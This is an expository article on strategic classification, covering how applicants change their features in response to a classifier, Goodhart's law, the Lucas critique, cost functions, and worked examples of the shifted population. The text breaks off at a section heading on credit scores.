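# Strategic classification: predicting how a population changes in response to a classifier

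## Why people's data change once a classifier is used on them

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who can react to them. A lender or a school fits a rule to past records and then uses it on new applicants. Some applicants know or guess what the rule rewards, and they change what it measures. The subject lies between machine learning and economics. Much of it concerns whether the rule-setter can predict how people will react before using the rule.

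*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the example of school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school that wants able pupils has reason to consider the number of books in an applicant's home. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the number matters can buy many that nobody reads before the admission decision. Their children are no better prepared, and the number of books is no longer a useful signal for the school.

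In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey of the field, Podimata mentions people who open extra credit accounts to raise their credit score before applying for a loan, and students who retake a standardised test or move to a school where they will rank higher in the class. These changes are gaming if the person's real suitability stays the same. Studying harder is improvement, because it also changes what the decision-maker cares about. The basic theory treats every change as gaming.

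The number of books is a feature, meaning a recorded fact about a person that is used to make a decision. A classifier is a rule that maps a person's features to accept or reject. The decision-maker, here the school, chooses the classifier, and the people it is applied to are the agents. Each agent also has a true label, such as whether a pupil will do well or a borrower will repay, which the decision-maker wants to know but cannot observe when deciding. The base distribution is the joint distribution of features and true labels before anyone reacts to the classifier. For the school, it is a table of how often each number of books occurs together with later success or failure.

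### Where the usual assumption fails

Supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that fits rules to labelled examples, assumes that new cases follow the same distribution as the training data. Let θ be the parameters of a classifier, such as the weight it puts on each feature and the cut-off for acceptance, and let D be the distribution of features and labels. The ordinary task is to find the θ with the lowest average error on D, which stays fixed during the search.

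Practitioners know that D can change. They call any difference between the training data and the data a classifier is later used on a distribution shift, and a recession or a new group of customers can cause one. The usual remedies assume that the new distribution is close to the old one, or that it drifts with time. Neither assumption fits the school. *Strategic ML*, a tutorial (Rosenfeld, 2024), calls the shift there model-dependent. In the basic theory, the only agents who move are those in a band just short of the line between reject and accept, and they all move onto the line. If the decision-maker draws the line elsewhere, a different band of people moves. A bigger sample of past applicants does not help predict this shift, because none of them faced the new rule. Testing the classifier on past records kept out of training fails for the same reason.

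To model this change, we replace the fixed distribution D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and labels that results when the decision-maker deploys the classifier with parameters θ. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the wider field that uses this map, which covers every way in which predictions alter what they predict. One of its examples is a traffic app that fills a quiet road by sending drivers there. The decision-maker now wants θ to have low error on D(θ). Changing θ affects this error by changing both the classifier's predictions and the population it is applied to. With only the base distribution, the decision-maker can account only for the first effect.

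Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the rule secret is a robust answer for the school. Information leaks out, outsiders can often infer a rule from the decisions it produces, and regulations require openness in some areas. But they accept that in certain cases the analysis may show that secrecy is necessary for good accuracy.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists met the same problem in the 1970s, after central banks began setting monetary targets. Each country chose the measure of the money supply that had been most steadily related to national income, and hence to inflation, and tried to control it. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart later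 wrote in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the measures governments had chosen as targets. He also calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

The law is now used well beyond central banking, usually in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and it has become rather vague. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people conflate under the name. For example, a measure can fail because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise, even if nobody reacts to the measure. The parents with their attics are an example of the variant the paper calls adversarial, in which an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. Even in that narrower form, the law is only a warning, and the school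 can't use it to predict how many parents will buy books or how many books they will buy.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments then used to compare policies. These models summarise how people behave, but people choose their behaviour to suit their situation, which includes the policy itself. Changing the policy therefore changes the relations that the model-builder estimated, so a model that forecasts well from quarter to quarter can still be useless for judging a new policy.

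One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that sellers see the price of their own goods and cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects demand for those goods or inflation in general. They then produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected. If average inflation has long been π, the data follow

output = trend + a × (inflation − π),

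and an economist who fits a line to them finds a steady link between higher inflation and higher output. A government might read that line as a menu and choose more inflation. Once sellers have learned the new average, however, π has gone up by as much as inflation has, the bracket is zero on average as before, and output is back at its trend. The line was an accurate description of sellers who expected the old policy.

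Lucas proposed treating the public's behaviour as a function of the policy rule and estimating that function, which is nearly the distribution map with policy in place of the classifier. He argued that an outsider can hope to forecast people's responses to a rule they know and understand, but that their responses to unannounced, irregular changes are unpredictable. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond therefore "must take the latter into their confidence". This gives a school or a lender a reason not to keep its rule secret. A hidden rule may be harder to game, but people's responses to it will also be harder to predict.

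Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is somewhat more general, because the authorities may also change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation, in order to report that they have met the target. It was the critique, though, that gave economists a research programme. If relations between aggregates shift with policy, economists should derive them from assumptions about individuals that do not shift, which they call microfoundations. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) summarise the hope, admitting that they oversimplify, that a policy with microfoundations would more accurately anticipate the response it provokes.

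### Two routes to the distribution map

The notation D(θ) doesn't specify why the data move or how far, and a decision-maker can observe D(θ) only after deploying the classifier θ. To predict how the data would change under a classifier that nobody has used yet, researchers have to add assumptions, and they have done so at two different levels.

One can make assumptions about the population as a whole. The commonest is a limit on how strongly the population reacts, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call sensitivity:

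W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right side is the distance between the parameters of two classifiers, times a constant ε. On the left, W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest average amount by which people's records must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 2 and a lender changes its weights by a distance of 0.1, the distribution of records shifts by at most 0.2. With ε = 0 nobody reacts, as in ordinary classification. The assumption is weak and therefore easy to believe, but it only limits the size of the shift and doesn't give its direction. After deploying one classifier, the lender can also bound the error another would have if deployed. That error is at most the second classifier's error on the present data plus a penalty that grows with ε and with the distance between the two classifiers. If they are very different, the penalty may be so large that the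 bound is useless.

A stronger assumption is that every record moves by an amount linear in the classifier's parameters θ, so that a record z₀ becomes z₀ + μθ for some fixed μ. Anyone who knows μ can then predict the data under any θ. But the natural way to learn μ is to observe how the data move under several classifiers, which again requires deploying them.

Strategic classification takes the other approach, which starts from the individual. It needs a response model, a rule that gives the features an agent will show based on their original features and the deployed classifier. In the standard version, agents change their features when the benefit of acceptance exceeds the cost of the change. To forecast the population, one draws a person from the base distribution, replaces their features with those the response model predicts, keeps their true label, and repeats this across the population.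 The resulting features and labels form the predicted D(θ).

A household that has 50 books and wants to show 100 must pay for the other 50. Given a survey of homes from before any announcement, the price of books and some estimate of what a place is worth to parents, the school can count the households that would buy books and estimate next year's figures under a cut-off of 100 or 300. It can gather all of this information without announcing a cut-off. Jagadeesan and colleagues make the same point about their own response model, in which agents aim at a slightly wrong version of the classifier. The decision-maker can estimate the costs and the size of the errors from information about individuals, and so find the best classifier "without ever deploying a classifier".

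A lender who learns by experiment how applicants react to a classifier makes real loans and refusals under rules that may turn out to be bad. Modeling how individuals respond is meant to avoid this by forecasting the reaction to any candidate classifier, including one very different from any in use.

A decision-maker who uses a model to predict people's responses depends on that model's accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a result by Lin and Zrnic for a decision-maker who models the distribution map and estimates it from n observations. The resulting classifier falls short of the best one by at most the sum of a statistical error, which shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and an error from the model being wrong, which more data can't remove. Methods that don't use a model avoid the second error but learn much more slowly. A somewhat wrong model can therefore still be the better choice when data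 are scarce, though how wrong it can be has to be determined empirically.

### From spam filters to applicants

Computer scientists first developed models of this kind for opponents rather than applicants. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied spam in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Spammers had learned to add innocent words to their emails and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and they found new tricks each time the filters were fixed. Existing methods allowed the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues proposed, each feature the spammer alters has a cost. The spammer finds the lowest-cost version of the message that will pass the filter, and sends it if the gain is worth the cost. This is close to the response rule of strategic classification.

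Hardt and colleagues describe this early work as modeling zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is exactly the other side's gain. The label does not quite fit, because Dalvi and colleagues give each player separate payoffs and costs. For example, a spammer in their model will not alter a message so much that it no longer sells anything. The model is still purely adversarial, since the honest senders in it never change their emails.

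Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, explain why the game between a fraudster and an email provider isn't zero-sum. The fraudster wants profit, not to make the provider do as badly as possible, so a provider who prepares for the worst possible opponent will often be too pessimistic. Brückner and Scheffer also consider games in which both sides move at once. Those games require the spammer to know nothing about the filter, but in practice a spammer can send test messages and see what gets through.

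Researchers modeled the problem as a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader makes a move it cannot take back, and the follower sees that move before choosing its own best response. The leader can therefore predict the follower's response to each possible move and choose the move with the best result. A school that expects parents to add up to 40 books might ask for 40 more than it otherwise would. Moving first reveals the leader's choice, but it also lets the leader influence what the follower will find worth doing. In Brückner and Scheffer's version, the learner leads by choosing a filter. The follower is a single imaginary player who represents all email senders, honest and dishonest, and can change their messages at a cost.

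Hardt and colleagues kept the order of moves but changed the follower. Their follower, Contestant, represents people drawn from a population. Each person wants to be accepted and incurs a cost c(x, x′) to move from features x to features x′. The decision-maker, Jury, wants its decision to match the true label for a person's original features. These aims often agree, as when a good college admits a good student. Jury is scored on the whole population, not just on the training sample as in Brückner and Scheffer's model, so a good classifier has to work on people the decision-maker has never seen.

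Rosenfeld counts more than a dozen assumptions in the basic form of this model. It assumes, for example, that the classifier is public, that everyone faces the same known costs, and that agents act rationally and independently. It also assumes that the training data are clean, meaning that nobody had yet adapted when the decision-maker collected them. A lender whose records come from applicants who already knew about credit scores does not have such data, and would have to reconstruct the base distribution before predicting how applicants will depart from it.

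## How the model predicts one person's response

In the standard model, an agent with features x who faces the classifier f shows the features

x′ = argmax_z [γ f(z) − c(x, z)].

Here z can be any set of features the agent could show, including their own. The term f(z) is 1 if the classifier accepts z and 0 if it rejects z, γ is the benefit of acceptance, and c(x, z) is the manipulation cost of going from x to z. "Argmax" means the z that makes the bracketed expression largest, which is the agent's best response.

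If staying put has zero cost, the search over all possible features reduces to a short procedure. An accepted agent already has the full benefit, and moving could only add a cost, so they stay. A rejected agent gets 0 by staying and can't get more by moving to other features that the classifier also rejects, so only accepted points could be an improvement. These all give the same benefit γ, so the agent finds the one with the lowest cost and moves there if that cost is below γ. Otherwise they stay.

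Suppose a school requires families to own 100 books, a book costs £4, and parents value a place at £300. A family with 50 books can reach the cut-off for £200, so it buys exactly 50 more. A family with 20 books would have to spend £320, so it buys none. The formula does not include the true label, so two families with the same number of books respond the same way even if only one of their children would do well at the school.

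The size of the benefit differs between papers. Hardt and colleagues label rejection −1 and acceptance +1 and leave out γ, so acceptance raises f by 1 − (−1) = 2, and their agents move only if the cost is below 2. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses the labels 0 and 1, which makes the limit 1. The difference is only one of units, because multiplying the benefit and the cost by the same number changes nobody's choice. A decision-maker therefore needs to know only how large the cost is relative to the benefit.

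Papers also differ on what the agent does when the lowest-cost accepted point costs exactly as much as acceptance is worth. Hardt and colleagues assume that the agent stays, while Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *The Strategic Perceptron*, assume that the agent moves. The difference rarely matters if features vary smoothly, but it can when they come in whole numbers, as a count of books does, and many people share the same value. When several accepted points tie for the lowest cost, Hardt and colleagues let the agent move to any of them. The choice doesn't affect who is accepted, but it does affect the features that the decision-maker records.

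### What a change costs

For a fixed γ, the cost function determines who changes their features and what they change them to. The table lists the common types, where a is a vector of cost weights, one per feature, and k is a constant.

| Type of cost | c(x, z) | Free changes |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | max{0, c₂(z) − c₁(x)} | Any move to features whose price is no higher than what the agent already has |
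| Linear | max{0, a · (z − x)} | Lowering any feature, and any trade between features that leaves the total price the same |
| Euclidean distance | k‖z − x‖ | None |
| Quadratic | k‖z − x‖² | None, but very small changes cost almost nothing |
| Fixed list of moves | Cost of the cheapest chain of listed moves from x to z, or infinite if no chain exists | None, or every listed move, depending on the version |

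A separable cost assigns each set of features a value that does not depend on how the agent reached them, and the cost of a change is the new value minus the old one. For the school, the value is what the books cost, and getting rid of books is free. Hardt and colleagues apply the same form to spam, where the cost of removing a malware link from a message is the revenue the spammer loses. A linear cost is a separable cost in which each feature adds a constant amount per unit.

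Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, object that this form is unrealistic, because for any two sets of features it makes the move free in at least one direction. The proof is short. Staying put is free, so c₂(x) ≤ c₁(x) for every x. Now add the price differences for going from x to z and for going back:

[c₂(z) − c₁(x)] + [c₂(x) − c₁(z)] = [c₂(z) − c₁(z)] + [c₂(x) − c₁(x)] ≤ 0.

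The two differences on the left can't both be positive, so at least one of the moves has zero cost. Their example is a student who averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature. In the model, either this student can pass as someone with 95 in mathematics and 80 in literature at zero cost, or a student with those marks can pass as this one at zero cost. In reality, both would have to work to change their marks.

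The objection does not affect the example with the books, where the free direction is throwing books away. It matters when a classifier uses several features that people cannot exchange for one another. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, avoid it by keeping the price list but allowing only upward moves, since a student cannot trade a worse record of extracurricular activities for a higher SAT score. The objection still applies to the model of Milli and colleagues. They make it free to move to any features with an equal or lower chance of a good outcome, reasoning that going bankrupt is easier than repaying a loan. But this also lets two applicants who are equally likely to repay swap features at no cost, however different they are. Separable costs remain popular partly because they allow an efficient learning algorithm, which a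 later section describes.

When the cost function is a distance, changing any feature in either direction has a cost. Ahmadi and colleagues use the Euclidean distance for settings in which one action can change several features at once. Where each feature needs its own action, they add up a separate cost for each, Σ kᵢ|zᵢ − xᵢ|. The plain Euclidean distance depends on units, because a one-unit change in income counts as much as a change of one in the number of credit cards. It also ignores links between features. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) replaces it with a Mahalanobis distance, which uses a matrix to set the cost of changing any two features together. A distance also assigns the same cost to making a feature worse as to making it better. This seems wrong for most applicants but rarely matters, since few of them want to look worse.

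Replacing the distance by its square leaves the nearest accepted point the same but changes the farthest an agent will go from γ/k to √(γ/k). If acceptance becomes four times as valuable, agents with the plain distance cost will go up to four times as far as before, and agents with the quadratic cost only up to twice as far. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) includes a quadratic cost that applies when no feature goes down and is zero for all other moves. Taken literally, this lets an agent lower one feature slightly and raise the rest at zero cost, so it makes sense only if agents cannot lower some features while raising others.

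Some features, such as owning a home, do not vary smoothly. For these, researchers often use a manipulation graph, a network in which each node is a set of features and each link is a change that a person could plausibly make. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), the cost of reaching a node z is the total cost of the lowest-cost path to it. In one variant, a person can follow a single link at no cost and can make no other move. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, point out that someone who knows the costs and the benefit can work out which moves are worth making, then keep only the graph of those moves.

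### The response to a linear classifier

With a linear classifier and the Euclidean distance we can solve the formula by hand. Let the classifier accept x when w · x ≥ b, where w is the list of weights and b the cut-off, and let each unit of distance cost 1. A rejected agent falls short by b − w · x. To get in, they need a change v with w · v ≥ b − w · x, and they want the shortest one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · v is at most ‖w‖‖v‖, and it reaches that value only if v points in the same direction as w. The shortest sufficient change is therefore parallel to w, which is at right angles to the boundary, and its length is (b − w · x)/‖w‖. So

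x′ = x + [(b − w · x)/‖w‖²] w if (b − w · x)/‖w‖ < γ, and x′ = x otherwise.

The band of agents who move is therefore γ wide. After they move, the classifier accepts everyone whose original features satisfied w · x > b − γ‖w‖. This is a linear rule with the same weights and a lower cut-off.

Take a lender that scores payment record and savings from 0 to 20 and accepts applicants with

3 × payment record + 4 × savings ≥ 62.

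The weights (3, 4) have length 5. Suppose γ is 3, so an applicant moves only if the line is less than 3 away. An applicant at (6, 8) has a score of 50 and needs 12 more points to reach 62, so the line is 12/5 = 2.4 away. The applicant moves to (7.44, 9.92), where the score is exactly 62. An applicant at (5, 7) has a score of 43 and would have to move 3.8, so this applicant stays. The lender therefore accepts everyone who originally scored more than 62 − 3 × 5 = 47.

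Suppose instead that a point of payment record costs 0.5 and a point of savings costs 1. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* gives the general rule: the agent changes the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Payment record adds 3/0.5 = 6 points of score per unit of cost and savings add 4, so the applicant at (6, 8) moves to (10, 8) at a cost of 2. If the cost is linear in the sense of Hardt and colleagues, with the same costs per point, lowering one feature offsets the cost of raising another. The applicant can then move to (18, 2), gaining 12 points of payment record and giving up 6 of savings, which gives a score of 62 at a cost of 0.5 × 12 − 1 × 6 = 0. Anyone with enough savings points to give up can get the loan at zero cost, unless the lender sets its weights in proportion to the costs per point.

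The same person ends up at (7.44, 9.92), (10, 8) or (18, 2), depending on the cost function. The lender accepts them in all three cases, but the forecast of the shifted data would be quite different in each.

The response also changes abruptly with the score. An applicant with a score of 47.1 moves a distance of 2.98, but one with 46.9 does not move. Ahmadi and colleagues stress that a slight change in the classifier's weights can likewise turn an agent's large move into none. A small error in γ or in the cost therefore leaves most individual predictions intact but makes those near the limit completely wrong.

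It is also hard to infer an agent's starting point from the data. Ahmadi and colleagues note that a decision-maker can compute the direction in which an agent would have moved but can't be sure how far. In one of their examples, agents can move up to 0.5, and an unqualified agent at (−0.5, −1) moves to (0, −1), where a qualified agent started, so their records are identical.

### Non-linear classifiers

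Lenders and other institutions often use classifiers with curved boundaries, such as neural networks. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies how agents' responses affect these classifiers. When the boundary is curved, agents no longer all move in the same direction, and the set of people the classifier accepts can have a different shape from the set it was meant to accept.

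With a distance cost of 1 per unit, every accepted point lets in all agents within a distance of γ. The accepted region therefore grows by γ on every side, and the rejected region shrinks. If a classifier accepts a disc of radius r, it ends up admitting everyone who started in a disc of radius r + γ. The curvature of a circle is one over its radius, so the curvature κ = 1/r becomes

κ/(1 + γκ) = 1/(r + γ).

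Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that this formula holds for smooth boundaries in general, except at points that disappear. A rejected pocket of radius r inside the accepted region has negative curvature, and its radius shrinks to r − γ. If r is less than γ, everyone in the pocket can reach the accepted region, so the pocket has no effect on who is accepted.

Some decisions therefore can't be produced by any classifier once people respond. The smallest group a classifier can admit is everyone within γ of a single point, so it can't admit a smaller cluster or a narrow strip without also admitting the people just around it. Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough one can come as close as we like to almost any rule. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that this is no longer true when agents are strategic. In their most extreme example, features lie on a line and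 each qualified person has an unqualified one close by on either side. Any accepted point that the qualified person can reach is also within reach of one of these neighbours, so accepting the qualified person always means accepting at least one unqualified one. The decision-maker can do no better than reject everybody.

Non-linear classifiers can still be worth using. In simulations with two overlapping groups, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld computed the best accuracy any classifier could achieve after agents responded. This accuracy fell as the overlap or the agents' reach increased, but where the groups overlapped heavily it stayed well above that of linear classifiers.

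They also conjectured that responses cannot make a learnable collection of classifiers unlearnable, where learnable means that enough training examples guarantee finding a nearly best member of the collection. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) has since given a counterexample. In a simple version on the number line, each set S of whole numbers from 1 to n has a classifier that accepts only one point just above each number in S, with a tiny offset that is different for every S. No two of these classifiers accept the same point, so the collection is very easy to learn. Now suppose that agents start at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on, and can move by up to a third. Whatever the offset, the agent a third above a number is accepted exactly when that number is in S. The classifiers can therefore produce every pattern of acceptances among these n agents.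 In the full construction n has no limit, which makes learning impossible.

Filmus and colleagues prove that a learnable class of classifiers remains learnable under strategic behavior whenever the classifiers and the moves available to each agent can both be defined using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers polynomial rules, common kinds of neural networks and the usual distance measures.

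An agent's response to a classifier usually has no closed form, and the agent may have several accepted regions nearby. Standard optimisation methods improve a guess by following the slope of the function, but f is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps. A common workaround is to replace f with the score h that the classifier computes before applying its cut-off, and to maximise h(z) − c(x, z). The modelled agent then wants a higher score rather than acceptance. With a linear classifier and a quadratic cost, everybody moves by the same amount, w/(2k), wherever they start. In the lender's case with k = 1, each applicant would gain 12.5 points. An applicant who started at 61 would overshoot the cut-off of 62, and one who started at 49 would stop just short of it.

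*Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) returns to the original problem and states it as a search for the lowest-cost z that the classifier accepts and that costs less than 2. The method adds a penalty for breaking either condition, then adjusts z to reduce the total of cost and penalties, raising the penalties for as long as z breaks a condition. On a linear test case it reproduced the exact answer. On other problems it can settle on an accepted point that is not the lowest-cost one. If the classifier rejects the result or the cost is too high, the method puts the agent back at x. It can therefore miss people who would game the classifier, but it doesn't predict gaming by people who wouldn't.

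They tried both methods on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting financial distress, with classifiers trained in the ordinary way. For a neural network whose score is a convex function of the features, the score-based method found that 27% of people could game the classifier, and the new method found 80%. For an ordinary neural network, both methods found about 61%. A follow-up, *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026), compared the methods on nine datasets. The new method found more people who could game the classifier on all nine with linear classifiers and on eight with neural networks. On data about bank customers, for example, it found that 24% could game a linear classifier, while the score-based method found 3%.

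These numbers are all lower bounds on what perfectly rational agents would do, and none describes real borrowers. They show that a forecast can be badly off even if the response model is right, because the software fails to find the best response. This error doesn't arise with linear classifiers and distance costs, which is one reason so much of the field has kept using them.

### What the rule assumes

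The model assumes that agents know the classifier exactly. Podimata traces this assumption to the field's origin in leader-follower games and considers it useful for studying the worst case but far from realistic. The model also assumes that agents calculate their best response without error. Milli and colleagues use this model but doubt that people play exact best responses. A later section covers models of people who are misinformed or make mistakes.

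The decision-maker knows the cost function, and in the basic version it is the same for everyone. Sundaram and colleagues distinguish costs that depend only on the change from costs that also depend on who is making it. Filmus and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which one feature measures a person's resources and determines how far they can move. Hu and colleagues model two groups, such as students who can pay for test preparation and students who can't, and any given change costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the other.

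The benefit is also the same for everyone, and everyone wants to be accepted. Sundaram and colleagues drop these assumptions too, by giving each agent their own benefit, which can be negative. Their example is the rules for who could get a COVID-19 test early in the pandemic. People who could work from home and had paid leave wanted a test, while some people on low incomes without leave preferred to avoid one, for fear of losing their pay. The same published rule would lead these two groups to change their answers in opposite directions.

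In the model, each agent moves only once. But for someone building a credit history over ten years, a step that isn't worthwhile now may be worthwhile by the next application. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies agents who can be promoted or relegated between levels over a long period.

Finally, each agent in the model decides independently of the others. The formula contains only one person's features, and f does not depend on what anyone else does. This assumption fails if the school has 100 places rather than a fixed cut-off, because each family that buys books raises the number of books the next family needs. It also fails if parents learn from their neighbours that books count, because whether a family responds then depends on whom it knows.

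## How individual responses add up to a shifted population

To predict how a whole population will react to a classifier θ, the decision-maker draws many people from the base distribution, applies the response model to each and keeps their true labels. The resulting pairs (x′, y) of new features and old labels are a sample from the predicted D(θ). The decision-maker can use them to estimate the distribution of the new features, the share of people θ would accept and its error rate, which is the share of pairs in which the decision on x′ differs from y. To try another classifier, the decision-maker repeats the steps from the same people's original features, which requires more computation but no new data. With a sample of 1,000 people and an error rate near 40%, random sampling typically shifts the estimated error rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

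The procedure needs a manipulation cost c, a benefit γ, and data from before anyone adapted. The data must include true labels for people the current rule rejects, since they include many of those who would move under a new rule. These labels are hard for a lender to get, because it normally learns whether someone repays only after lending to them.

People with the same features may respond differently. Jagadeesan and colleagues allow for this by giving each person a randomly drawn response type. For example, a lender might assume that 30% of people never change anything and that the rest play a best response. The lender then draws each person's type at random before applying the response model to them.

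### A worked example

Suppose half the people are qualified and half are not, and the decision-maker sees a single score for each person. Qualified people's scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, written N(1, 0.5), and unqualified people's scores follow N(0, 0.5). Moving a score by d lowers a person's utility by d, and acceptance raises it by γ = 1, so a rejected person moves if the threshold is less than 1 away.

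Let the threshold be 0.5, halfway between the two means. We write Φ(t) for the share of a bell curve that lies below the point t standard deviations from its mean. If nobody reacts, the mistakes are

- qualified people rejected: Φ((0.5 − 1)/0.5) = Φ(−1) = 15.9%
- unqualified people accepted: 1 − Φ((0.5 − 0)/0.5) = 1 − Φ(1) = 15.9%

Each group is half the population, so the error is ½ × 15.9% + ½ × 15.9% = 15.9%. By symmetry, no other threshold gives a lower error on these data.

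Now let everyone play a best response. An unqualified person who starts at −0.3 pays 0.8 to reach 0.5 and gets in. One who starts at −0.7 would have to pay 1.2, and stays. The classifier therefore accepts everyone who started above −0.5:

- qualified people rejected: Φ((−0.5 − 1)/0.5) = Φ(−3) = 0.1%
- unqualified people accepted: 1 − Φ((−0.5 − 0)/0.5) = 1 − Φ(−1) = 84.1%

The error is ½ × 0.1% + ½ × 84.1% = 42.1%. People who started between −0.5 and 0.5 all move to a score of exactly 0.5. They make up Φ(−1) − Φ(−3) = 15.7% of the qualified and Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 68.3% of the unqualified, which is 42.0% of everybody. About four in five of them are unqualified.

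If the threshold is 1.5, the classifier accepts everyone who started above 0.5. It would have accepted the same people with a threshold of 0.5 and no reaction, so the error returns to 15.9%. Again 42.0% of people move, this time to exactly 1.5, and about four in five of them are qualified. With the lower threshold, everyone who moves would have been accepted without moving. A later section discusses this burden.

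| Threshold | Who reacts | Share accepted | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nobody | 50.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | Everybody | 92.0% | 0.1% | 84.1% | 42.1% |
| 1.5 | Nobody | 8.0% | 84.1% | 0.1% | 42.1% |
| 1.5 | Everybody | 50.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The threshold of 1.5 causes as much error in a population that doesn't react as a threshold of 0.5 causes in one that does. Smaller mistakes in the response model cause less error. If acceptance is really worth 0.8, a threshold of 1.5 accepts everyone who started above 0.7, and the error is 17.8% instead of the forecast 15.9%. If acceptance is worth only 0.5, the error is 26.1%.

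Jagadeesan and colleagues give a general bound on this kind of harm. Let ξ be the largest gap, under any candidate classifier, between the forecast probability of an event and its true probability. The forecast may understate the error of the decision-maker's chosen classifier by up to ξ and overstate the error of the best classifier by up to ξ, so the chosen classifier's true error is at most 2ξ higher than the best one's. The bound is reassuring only when ξ is small, since a ξ of 0.05 already allows an error rate 10 percentage points above the best.

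But the decision-maker doesn't need to know how everyone would respond. If nobody accepts a cost above γ, the only responses that matter are from people who could cross a candidate threshold at a cost of γ or less. In the example, suppose acceptance is worth only 0.1 and the decision-maker is choosing among thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6. Then only people with scores from 0.4 to 0.7, about one in seven, can affect the comparison. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the smaller this share is, the fewer individual responses the decision-maker has to observe.

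### The spike and the empty band

At a threshold of 0.5, the forecast has 42% of people at exactly 0.5 and nobody between −0.5 and 0.5. The other 58% stay where they started. The standard model typically produces this kind of spike at the threshold, with an empty band below it. When there are several features, the spike lies along the whole boundary. The lender who requires 3 × payment record + 4 × savings ≥ 62 would find many applicants with a total of exactly 62 and none between 47 and 62.

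Proposition 1 of Jagadeesan and colleagues generalizes this. They assume that the base distribution is continuous, so no single score has a positive share of the people, and that every change has a cost that rises with the distance moved. (The second assumption rules out the separable and linear costs described earlier, which make some changes free.) Under these assumptions, if everyone plays a best response, D(θ) either equals the base distribution or is not continuous.

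Suppose an agent moves from x to a point z inside the accepted region, beyond the boundary. The straight line from x to z crosses the boundary at a point the classifier also accepts. That point is closer to x and therefore costs less to reach, so z was not a best response. Hence everyone who moves stops on the boundary. The boundary held a zero share of the population before the move and holds a positive share afterward, so the new distribution is not continuous. The band just short of the boundary is empty because anyone there can reach the boundary for less than γ, so nobody stays there.

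Jagadeesan and colleagues consider two common ways of relaxing the model to make it more realistic and conclude that neither is enough to smooth this out.

If costs vary between people, each person's cost determines whether they move, but the lowest-cost accepted point on a one-dimensional scale is still the threshold, so the spike remains. Suppose half the people in the example have a cost of 1 per unit and the other half have a cost of 4. The second group moves only if the threshold is less than 0.25 away. The empty band therefore shrinks to the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5, and the stretch from −0.5 to 0.25 contains only people with high costs.

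This argument requires a limit on how high costs can go. If some people can't change their score at all, they stay in the band, so it is thin rather than empty. If 30% of people in the example were like this, 12.6% of the population would still have scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and the spike would contain 29.4%. Real populations surely include such people, so it is more reasonable to look for a dip next to a spike than for an empty band.

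The other relaxation lets agents play approximate best responses, meaning any move that leaves them nearly as well off as the best one, say within 0.1. An agent who starts at 0.3 can then stop anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6, so the exact spike disappears. But the agent will not stop at 0.45, because that move has a cost of 0.15 and still ends in rejection. Some agents on the margin may now stay put or move a little without reaching the threshold, but the empty band below the threshold shrinks only from 1 to 0.9.

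Errors in forecasting the band matter more than errors in forecasting the spike. If a person overshoots to 0.6 instead of stopping at 0.5, their predicted position is wrong but their predicted decision is still correct, because the classifier accepts them either way. If a person remains in the band, the classifier rejects someone who was predicted to be accepted.

Neither feature is inherent to adding up individual responses. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this method can produce any distribution map, provided that the share of qualified people stays fixed and the responses can be arbitrarily complicated. The jump comes only from the standard response rule. A later section examines their alternative, noisy response, which removes the jump by letting people aim at slightly wrong thresholds.

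### Credit scores around 620

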